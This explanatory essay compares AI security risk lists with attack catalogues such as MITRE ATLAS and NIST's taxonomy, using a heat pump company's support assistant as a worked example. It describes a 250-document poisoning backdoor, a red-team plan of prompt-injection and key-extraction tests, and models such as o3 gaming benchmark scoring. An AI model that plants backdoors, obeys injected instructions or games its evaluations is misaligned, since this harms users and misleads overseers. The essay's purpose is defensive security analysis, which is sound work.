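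The poison was meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. The researchers tested this on 300 prompts, with and without the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Without the trigger, the models produced normal text.

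The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. The table compares that fixed amount with the 0.1% share that an earlier study used.

| Model | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 7,100 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |

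The larger model would be about 22 times harder to poison if attackers needed to control a fixed share of the training data. If they need a fixed number of documents, it is no harder and may be easier, because a larger training set has more places to insert them. An engineer who followed BIML's advice and found that outsiders controlled 0.001% of the data might well have stopped worrying. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that share would be about 1,500 documents, six times as many as the attack needed.

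Souly and colleagues then continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, this time with a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Again, the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on predicted the attack's success much better than their share did. The same held when they fine-tuned two chat models with a backdoor that switched off their refusals. For one of these, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution of the poison in larger training sets.

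The experiments stop at 13 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the number of poisoned documents needed stays near 250 for the much larger models that suppliers sell. The backdoors tested produced simple behaviours, gibberish and a change of language, and more complicated ones may need more examples. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive a supplier's safety training, and they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They also did not have to get their documents past anyone's filters. They describe their results as a reason to work on defences and say that they did not demonstrate a complete attack.

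Even so, the result means that an engineer should ask whether an outsider could get a few hundred documents into the training set, which is a better question than BIML's. For anyone who trains on the open web, the answer is almost certainly yes, so the useful work is filtering the data and testing the finished model for backdoors. In 2020, McGraw and colleagues used expert judgement and were right to rank poisoning second, but they were wrong about how to judge its size, and it took an expensive experiment to find the right measure.

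### How many attacks have left the laboratory

Much of the evidence behind attack lists also comes from experiments. A large part of the research literature covers gradient methods for making adversarial examples, such as projected gradient descent. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argued that actual attackers use simple tactics instead. Several of them worked for companies that deal with attackers every day, including Meta and Norton. The paper's material included 100 phishing pages that had evaded detection and entries from a 2021 contest to fool an anti-phishing system. The people who held up photographs to ID.me's face checks also used simple tactics.

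Outsiders have particularly little access to network intrusion detection models. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that an intruder can't normally see the model's parameters or send it test queries. It also cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the observation that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade such a system. The paper repeats this older finding without a new search, so it can't rule out more recent cases.

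Practitioners described a similar picture before chatbots became common. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Kathrin Grosse and colleagues asked 139 of them whether anyone had ever got around their AI systems, and 24 said yes. Only five of those described an attack on machine learning itself:

- **Evasion:** Three replies fit this category. One concerned job seekers who spammed a recruitment system to work out what it rewarded. The other two concerned recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.
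- **Poisoning:** There were two cases. In the clearer one, a partner company's employees, who were labelling training data and felt threatened by automation, stalled or sabotaged the work.

Of the other 19 replies, six described data breaches, four described ordinary security problems such as stolen computing power, and nine were too vague to classify. The sabotage is close to BIML's 2020 example of a malicious labeler who counts every tank twice, but BIML gave no case to support that example. Another participant had seen something like poisoning without an attacker. Because of a badly configured filter, one family of malware was so common in the training data that it made the new model worse than the old one.

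The survey can't be used to estimate how common attacks are across industry, partly because Grosse and colleagues recruited many participants through online communities. Participants also could report only the attacks they noticed, and a successful backdoor is designed to go unnoticed. Those who dismissed poisoning most often said that outsiders had no access to their training data, but few firms that rent a language model could say that today.

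Incident records are limited evidence about attacks because they mix attacks with other failures. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, report that the AI Incident Database held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, including a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a wrongful arrest based on face recognition. The database has optional fields for details such as the attacker's intent, but contributors fill them in inconsistently, so a count of attacks based on those fields would miss some. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, listed 40 vulnerabilities and only ten reports of concrete cases. One of the ten describes a fault rather than an attack, in which a model judged the same neutral sentence about a film differently depending on the country it named.

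Krawczyk and colleagues also repeat a count of 500 adversarial attacks from a dataset that carries ATLAS's name. These can't all be ATLAS's own case studies, because MITRE had published only 33 by September 2025. Not every case study involves a criminal. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) re-examined the case studies then in ATLAS and put attacks that academics had carried out without malice in a separate category, some of them against systems in real use. The four OpenClaw attacks that MITRE analysed in 2026 also came from researchers.

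MITRE grades a technique as "realized" if attackers have used it in a real incident. This is the most useful indication so far of the evidence behind an entry, because it separates techniques used in real attacks from those shown only in research. However, a technique that criminals have used once gets the same grade as one they use every day, and the grade depends on victims noticing an attack and being willing to talk about it. The grade is therefore good evidence that a technique is dangerous, but its absence is not evidence that a technique is safe.

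### Counting the warnings that did not come true

BIML's success in anticipating feedback loops is weak evidence of foresight, because its 2020 list contains 78 risks by its own count. If each had an independent one in twenty chance of becoming a prominent problem, about four would do so by luck, and the chance of at least two would be about 91%. A fairer check includes the risks that BIML thought most important and a danger it barely foresaw.

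| Danger | What BIML wrote in 2020 | What else was known | Who gave the earlier warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback loops | Listed on the strength of a rumour, outside the top ten | Shumailov and colleagues published their first version in 2023 | The risk list |
| Data poisoning | Ranked second, with advice to consider the fraction | Researchers had already poisoned spam filters and image classifiers | Attack research |
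| Adversarial examples | Ranked first | Researchers had made many, but the evidence from real attackers pointed to simpler methods | Attack research, which may have overstated the danger |
| Prompt injection | One general sentence about mixing data with API information | Arce and colleagues had told designers in 2014 to separate data from instructions | A general design rule |

Feedback loops are the risk list's clearest success. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, distinguish model collapse from poisoning partly because collapse needs no adversary, so it would not belong in a catalogue of attacks. BIML anticipated the risk but not how important it would become. It moved recursive pollution to first place in January 2024, after Shumailov and colleagues had released their experiments, and McGraw cited those experiments in interviews, so the ranking was at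 least partly a response to evidence.

The poisoning and adversarial example rows favour attack research, but they also show how laboratory work can mislead. Researchers could make adversarial examples easily and measure them precisely, so they produced many, and the size of that literature may have helped put the subject at the top of BIML's own list. The prompt injection row shows a different weakness, because the rule from 2014 was correct and early but too general to stop designers from building chatbots that broke it.

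Four cases are too few to show which method gives better warnings, especially since BIML drew on attack research for many of its entries. A proper test would have to start before anyone knows the results. For BIML's 81 language model risks from 2024, reviewers could write down now what would count as each one coming true, then grade all 81 in five years, including any that have been forgotten. They could grade ATLAS's "feasible" techniques in the same way, by counting those that criminals had started to use. In the meantime, BIML could follow MITRE's practice and mark each entry as a judgement, an experimental result or a recorded incident. Recursive pollution would now move from judgement to experimental result.

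## What each kind of list is good for: design, ranking and testing

An entry can be well supported by evidence and still be of little use for a particular task. Suppose the heat pump company is still planning its support assistant. It has to choose a design, decide which problems to spend money on first, and test the assistant before customers rely on it. Both kinds of list can help with all three tasks, though not equally well.

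### Design: choices made before building

An engineer who reads BIML's entry on looping at this stage can stop the assistant from repeating its own mistakes from the ticket archive in several ways. The software could leave the assistant's replies out of the search index, or include only those that a member of staff has checked. It could also label every stored passage with its author, which requires one extra database field and lets the company change later which passages it includes. If the company notices the problem a year after launch, it will have thousands of tickets that don't record who wrote each reply.

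BIML's question about who has access to stored data leads to a choice with bigger trade-offs. The assistant could search every ticket or only those of the customer who is writing. If it searches only that customer's tickets, the model never receives anyone else's, so neither a mistake nor a hidden instruction can bring another customer's ticket into a reply. But the assistant could no longer reuse one customer's solution for another unless the company first removed the personal details. The company would also need customers to sign in, since anyone can forge the sender's address on an email.

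BIML intended its list to be used this way. In the abstract of an NDSS conference talk, McGraw describes the language model list as "a baseline and a set of risks to consider" when analysing a specific system. The engineer still has to work out the remedy, because the entry on looping doesn't cover archives or author labels. The method also can't be applied inside a supplier's black box, because the company can choose the supplier but not the design.

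Red teamers also notice design problems. Tim Schulz, who founded Verizon's AI red team, told McGraw on the Silver Bullet Security Podcast about a 2024 discussion of what would happen if a model failed or misbehaved. The security staff expected logs detailed enough to reconstruct the cause, but the machine learning engineers had only a record of calls to the model. Engineers can easily include logging in a new design, but they can't later recover information the system didn't record.

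Schulz also said a defence that stopped every prompt injection would be "dead on arrival" if it added 60 seconds to each request. That is probably true of a chatbot. Customers who email a heat pump company don't expect an answer within a minute, so this company could use a slow check that most others would reject. Whether a delay is acceptable depends on what the system is for, so designers can't determine it from a general list.

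Schulz also suggests using linear probes, which affects the choice of model. A linear probe is a small classifier that detects signs of a particular concept in a model's internal activity. Schulz considers probes much better at catching abuse than filters outside the model, but they require access to the model's internals, which most suppliers don't provide. Schulz now runs Starseer, a company that sells tools for inspecting models, and McGraw is on its advisory board, so neither is a neutral judge of probes. The company choosing a model would still have to consider them before signing a contract, because it couldn't easily add them to a rented model later.

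### Ranking: three ways to decide what comes first

Suppose the company launches anyway and, a year later, has three problems to rank. The figures in this table are invented.

| Problem | Expert's rank | Estimated loss per year | Cases recorded in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions make the assistant send out customers' details | 1 | 2% chance × €500,000 = €10,000 | 0 |
| A connector update secretly copies outgoing mail | 2 | 1% chance × €600,000 = €6,000 | 0 |
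| The assistant quotes an outdated manual | 3 | 40 cases × €400 = €16,000 | 31 |

Expert judgement is quick and can be used before any data exist, which is why BIML used it for both of its top-ten lists. But a reader who disagrees with the order has no evidence to check. Security experts may also rank an attack above a dull fault simply because they study attacks.

Multiplying likelihood by damage makes the reasoning visible and lets the company compare a loss with the cost of preventing it. But if the chance of the first problem, a €500,000 loss, were 5% instead of 2%, its expected loss would be €25,000 and it would move to the top. A single company has no data to tell 2% from 5%. The calculation also treats a 2% chance of losing €500,000 as equal to 25 losses of €400, although only the first might bankrupt the firm. Vassilev and colleagues define risk similarly, by the threat from an event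 and the severity of its outcome, but they do not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends on the context.

Observed frequency is good evidence about the manual, which has 31 recorded cases, but it is almost no evidence about the other two problems. Even if leaks happened at an average rate of three a year, about one year in twenty would pass without any, and staff can't count leaks they never noticed. Pooling records from many companies helps, as OWASP did when it gave incidents a quarter of the weight in its 2026 ranking, but companies differ in what they defend and report.

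Removing the old manual costs almost nothing, so the company should do it today whatever its rank. It needs a careful estimate only when two expensive remedies compete for the same money. In that case, it should use a range of probabilities and check whether the order changes. The lists supply candidates for the ranking but not the numbers. A team that started from ATLAS would have known more about which attacks have happened elsewhere, but it would have left out the manual, which has the highest expected loss in the table.

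### Testing: from an attack list to a plan

A hired or in-house red team can start from an attack list. The testers cross out techniques that don't apply, or that only the supplier could test, such as poisoning the model's original training data. For each remaining technique, they write down what they will do, what access they assume the attacker has, and what result counts as a success. They also plant fake customer records and a dummy key in the system, so that a successful attack is easy to recognise and doesn't expose anyone's real details.

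| ATLAS technique | What the testers do | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Email a question with hidden instructions to send another customer's details | A fake customer's details arrive at the testers' address |
| Triggered prompt injection | Store instructions in a ticket that should take effect when somebody mentions a refund | The assistant follows them when a later email asks about a refund |
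| Credentials from AI agent configuration | Ask the assistant, directly and indirectly, to read its own settings | The dummy key appears in a reply |
| Retrieval content crafting | Put a false pressure setting in a ticket | The assistant gives that setting to a different customer |

The same prompt can produce different replies, so testers repeat each attack and record how often it works. They can also use existing software. Vassilev and colleagues mention AgentDojo, which measures how easily instructions in tool output can hijack an agent, and the open-source tools Garak and PyRIT, which help developers look for weaknesses. The team reruns the same tests after a fix or a change of model. Schulz wanted the Verizon team to tell defenders what to fix as well as "poking holes", which makes a report much more useful to its readers.

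BIML's entries take more work to test because someone must first devise a test, whereas an ATLAS technique already describes something a person can do. To test for overconfidence, for example, the company could add some wrong replies to the queue that staff review and count how many the staff catch.

The testers also need to know what the system is supposed to do. Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'* summarises a report from the hacker conference DEF CON that found public red teaming of a model was impossible because documentation of its intended behaviour was fragmented. Without that documentation, a tester who gets a strange answer can't tell whether it is a failure. The heat pump company can avoid this problem more easily than the maker of a general-purpose model, because it knows what its assistant should do.

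### McGraw's argument against penetration testing

McGraw told Farrow that "you cannot pen test your way to security". A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system, usually once it is finished. McGraw sees rewording prompts to get past a model's restrictions as much the same activity, enjoyable and sometimes revealing, but no way to make a model secure. A successful attack proves that a hole exists, but after a failed one, a different attack or the same one repeated might still succeed.

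Many failures do prove something, and it is possible to work out how much. Suppose testers try 300 attacks on the assistant and none succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has the same probability p of success, the chance of 300 failures in a row is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

When p is 1%, this is about 0.049. So if the true success rate were 1% or more, the testers would see no successes less than 5% of the time. They can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit after n attempts with no successes is roughly 3/n.

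A limit of 1% may not be reassuring, because emails cost almost nothing to send and at that rate an attacker who sent 100 would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep an attacker with 1,000 attempts below a 5% chance of any success, the rate would have to be about 0.005%, and the testers would need nearly 60,000 failures in a row to show it. Independent attacks are also hard to produce. If the 300 attacks are rewordings of a single trick, they may all fail for the same reason, and the company would learn little more than it would from one attack.

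The larger problem is that the limit applies only to attacks like those tried. Suppose a filter stopped all 300 because they were in English. An attacker who discovers this can write the next one in Danish, and the 300 results set no limit on its chance of success. In 2025, researchers found that attacks adapted to each defence defeated most of the published defences they examined. McGraw's conclusion is therefore right for any attacker who can study the defence and adapt to it, which includes most attackers worth worrying about.

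### Does NIST make the mistake McGraw describes?

In the Farrow interview, McGraw goes further and accuses NIST of making this mistake. He says that NIST has been "piling up the attacks" and that it believes people can declare a new system secure if they try the known attacks on it and find nothing. McGraw does not name a document that states this view or an official who holds it.

The edition of NIST's taxonomy current at the time doesn't support the charge. NIST announced that edition in January 2024, two months before the interview appeared, and told developers there was "no foolproof defense" against the attacks. According to IT World Canada's *NIST issues cybersecurity guide for AI developers*, the report called red teaming before deployment vital but said a lack of reliable benchmarks made it hard to judge how well defences performed.

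The 2025 edition is more explicit. Vassilev and colleagues write that the value of a defence depends on how it copes with unforeseen attacks as well as existing ones, and that new defences often look powerful until somebody tries a different attack. They advise organisations that place a lot of trust in a model to consider "practices and measures beyond adversarial testing", which is close to McGraw's position.

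A fairer complaint is that a hurried manager could treat the numbered index as a checklist, tick off 23 attacks and approve the product. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy, and they deliberately don't address how an organisation should decide whether to use a system. NIST warns against this use of the index, but the warning is near the back of a long report, and the manager may not see it.

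### The best case for red teaming

Red teaming can be useful without proving a system secure. Vassilev and colleagues argue that testing can close off many routes and so make an attack harder than a would-be attacker is willing or able to manage. A fraudster who wants a refund will probably give up sooner than an intelligence service, so closing the easy routes is valuable even if difficult ones stay open.

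Testing also answers questions that a design review can't. For example, engineers can't tell from a model's parameters whether it will follow an instruction hidden in a ticket, but they can find out by sending it the ticket. A successful attack is also hard for a manager to dismiss, and it may lead to funding for a design change recommended in a risk list months earlier.

Testers can also look beyond known attacks. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the company is offering $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models. Contestants can study a model's responses and invent new attacks, which makes the test more realistic and avoids the mistake McGraw attributes to NIST. The contest still can't guarantee that a model is secure, since a criminal may have more to gain than the prize money and isn't bound by a closing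 date.

### Why a benchmark is not a security meter

Companies would like a security score, which would be simpler than a design review or a red team. In its May 2026 paper *No Security Meter for AI*, BIML argues that no benchmark can provide one. It points out that benchmarks are narrow and suffer from contamination, and that security is an emergent property of a whole system. The same model could be fairly safe in an assistant that only drafts replies and dangerous in one that can empty the company's mailbox, but its benchmark score would be identical.

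BIML also distinguishes a model that is good at security work from one that is itself secure. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, has released a benchmark of 14,822 code samples that tests whether a model can tell real vulnerabilities from code that only looks risky. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes a benchmark from the testing lab Irregular that measures whether models can carry out attacks such as reaching a restricted network. Both benchmarks measure skill at security work, so a model could get full marks on them and still follow malicious instructions in an email.

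*How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) gives the scores from the Berkeley study of eight agent benchmarks that BIML cites. A program written to exploit the benchmarks rather than solve their tasks scored at or near 100% on six of them, about 98% on GAIA, and 73% on OSWorld. BIML's summary that all eight allowed near-perfect scores is therefore slightly too strong, although 73% without solving any tasks is still a bad result for a benchmark.

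In a later paper, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, the Berkeley team (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults in benchmarks into eight classes. In some benchmarks, the agent shares an environment with the marking software and can interfere with it. In others, the agent can reach the answers or has permissions it doesn't need. The team built an automated tool, BenchJack, that looks for such faults and proves them by building exploits. It found 219 faults across ten benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a task.

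Models also find these shortcuts without being told to. METR, a research organisation cited by Wang and colleagues, saw two older models, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, game the scoring in more than 30% of evaluation runs. NIST found models looking up published solutions to hacking exercises and crashing servers with crude attacks when the exercise called for exploiting a particular vulnerability. An earlier audit, *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), found implementation flaws in more than half of the agent benchmarks it covered. In one benchmark, an agent could pass some tasks by doing nothing.

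This evidence only partly supports BIML's position. Most of the Berkeley benchmarks measure skills such as programming or using a web browser, so the study shows that people can fake a score for skill, but it doesn't test a security benchmark. Many of the faults could also be fixed. Wang and colleagues repeatedly used BenchJack to attack four of the better-designed benchmarks and patch the flaws it found, which reduced the share of tasks it could cheat on from nearly 100% to under 10%. In two of the four, it could no longer cheat on any task within three rounds.

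The repair is a small success for red teaming, although a benchmark that withstands BenchJack may not withstand a different attacker. The team also combined the attack-based and risk-based approaches. They began with recorded cases of cheating, identified the design fault behind each, and turned the faults into 30 questions that a designer can answer before releasing a benchmark.

Some researchers want to improve benchmarks rather than abandon them. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and recommend using established principles of risk management, stating what a test can and can't measure, and reporting probabilities. For security, this could mean reporting that an agent obeyed 4% of a stated set of injections when the attacker had ten attempts at each. This figure would help a buyer compare two models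 against those attacks and would be much harder to mistake for a measure of security in general.

### Judging the organisation instead of the product

BIML draws its alternative from the history of software security. It says that over 30 years the field moved from penetration tests to code analysis and architectural risk analysis, and then to assessing how organisations work. The best-known tool for this last step is the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a survey of what companies do to make their software secure. A company can compare its practices with those of the surveyed companies and see, for example, that it doesn't review designs before building, although most of its competitors do.

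In *BSIMM*, McGraw describes the survey as a reflection of software security, not a guide to doing it. He wrote the first edition with Sammy Migues and Brian Chess in 2009 and stayed directly involved for ten years. The proposal to do the same for AI therefore comes from someone with long experience of running BSIMM and a personal interest in its reputation. Black Duck, a software company, now publishes BSIMM, and the fifteenth edition covers 121 organisations in eight sectors. BIML answers only "Probably" to the question of whether this kind of measurement will work for AI.

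Similar schemes exist for AI. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has a maturity model with twelve categories and five levels, which it says is "not a measurement of any single AI project". UVCyber's *AISec Program Assessment*, a commercial service, uses BSIMM's method of interviewing staff and scores an organisation on 64 activities.

Good process does not prove that a product is secure. The heat pump company could train its programmers, hold design reviews, keep an inventory of its AI systems and earn a high score, yet still build an assistant that searches every customer's tickets. The practices that a survey finds to be common may also not be the ones that work, since companies copy one another. To show that the practices reduce harm, somebody would have to compare the breaches, or the faults that testers find, at organisations with high and low scores.

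CERIAS (2026), the security research centre at Purdue University, recalls a related objection from Pascal Meunier, who argued that practices "based on experience" are brittle when intelligent adversaries invent new attacks. The argument applies to BSIMM too, because a survey can record only what companies have already learned to do. It applies even more to AI, where most companies have had only a few years to learn.

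BIML could reply that a test result goes out of date sooner than an organisation's practices do. The supplier may replace the model next month, and 300 clean trials on the old model will be weak evidence about the new one. A company that always reviews changes, limits permissions and reruns its tests will be better prepared for the replacement. This is a good reason to assess an organisation's practices, but a customer deciding whether to trust a particular assistant would still need evidence about that assistant.

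### Who uses which list

Security teams mostly use attack lists, because their daily work is to detect and respond to attacks. Examples include the banks and security companies that contribute to ATLAS, and the makers of products such as ThreatQ that import its techniques. Model developers also tend to start from attacks. Vassilev and colleagues note that some developers include structured red teaming in their pre-release checks, and cite NIST guidance on managing misuse that includes such testing.

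Auditors and assessors need something they can verify from documents and interviews, so they more often work with controls and practices. The Cloud Security Alliance publishes a matrix of AI controls alongside its maturity model. It designed the model's objectives for a whole security programme, but says people can also use them to assess a single deployment. Standards bodies need stable definitions. NIST intends its taxonomy to inform other standards and practice guides by giving them a common language. A classification of attacks can do this even if it leaves out other kinds of failure.

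BIML's lists have fewer visible users. IriusRisk built the 2020 risks into its threat-modelling software, and the security writer Schneier called *No Security Meter for AI* a "Good report" and reprinted its summary. RAND, the American research organisation, includes BIML among the abbreviations in its AI security tool, along with NIST and OWASP, but this doesn't show that BIML's risks shaped the tool's recommendations.

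Risk lists probably have more influence than their visible use suggests. Defenders have a reason to share ATLAS technique numbers, but a company that used BIML's list to find and fix a flaw before releasing a product has no reason to tell anyone and no incident to report.
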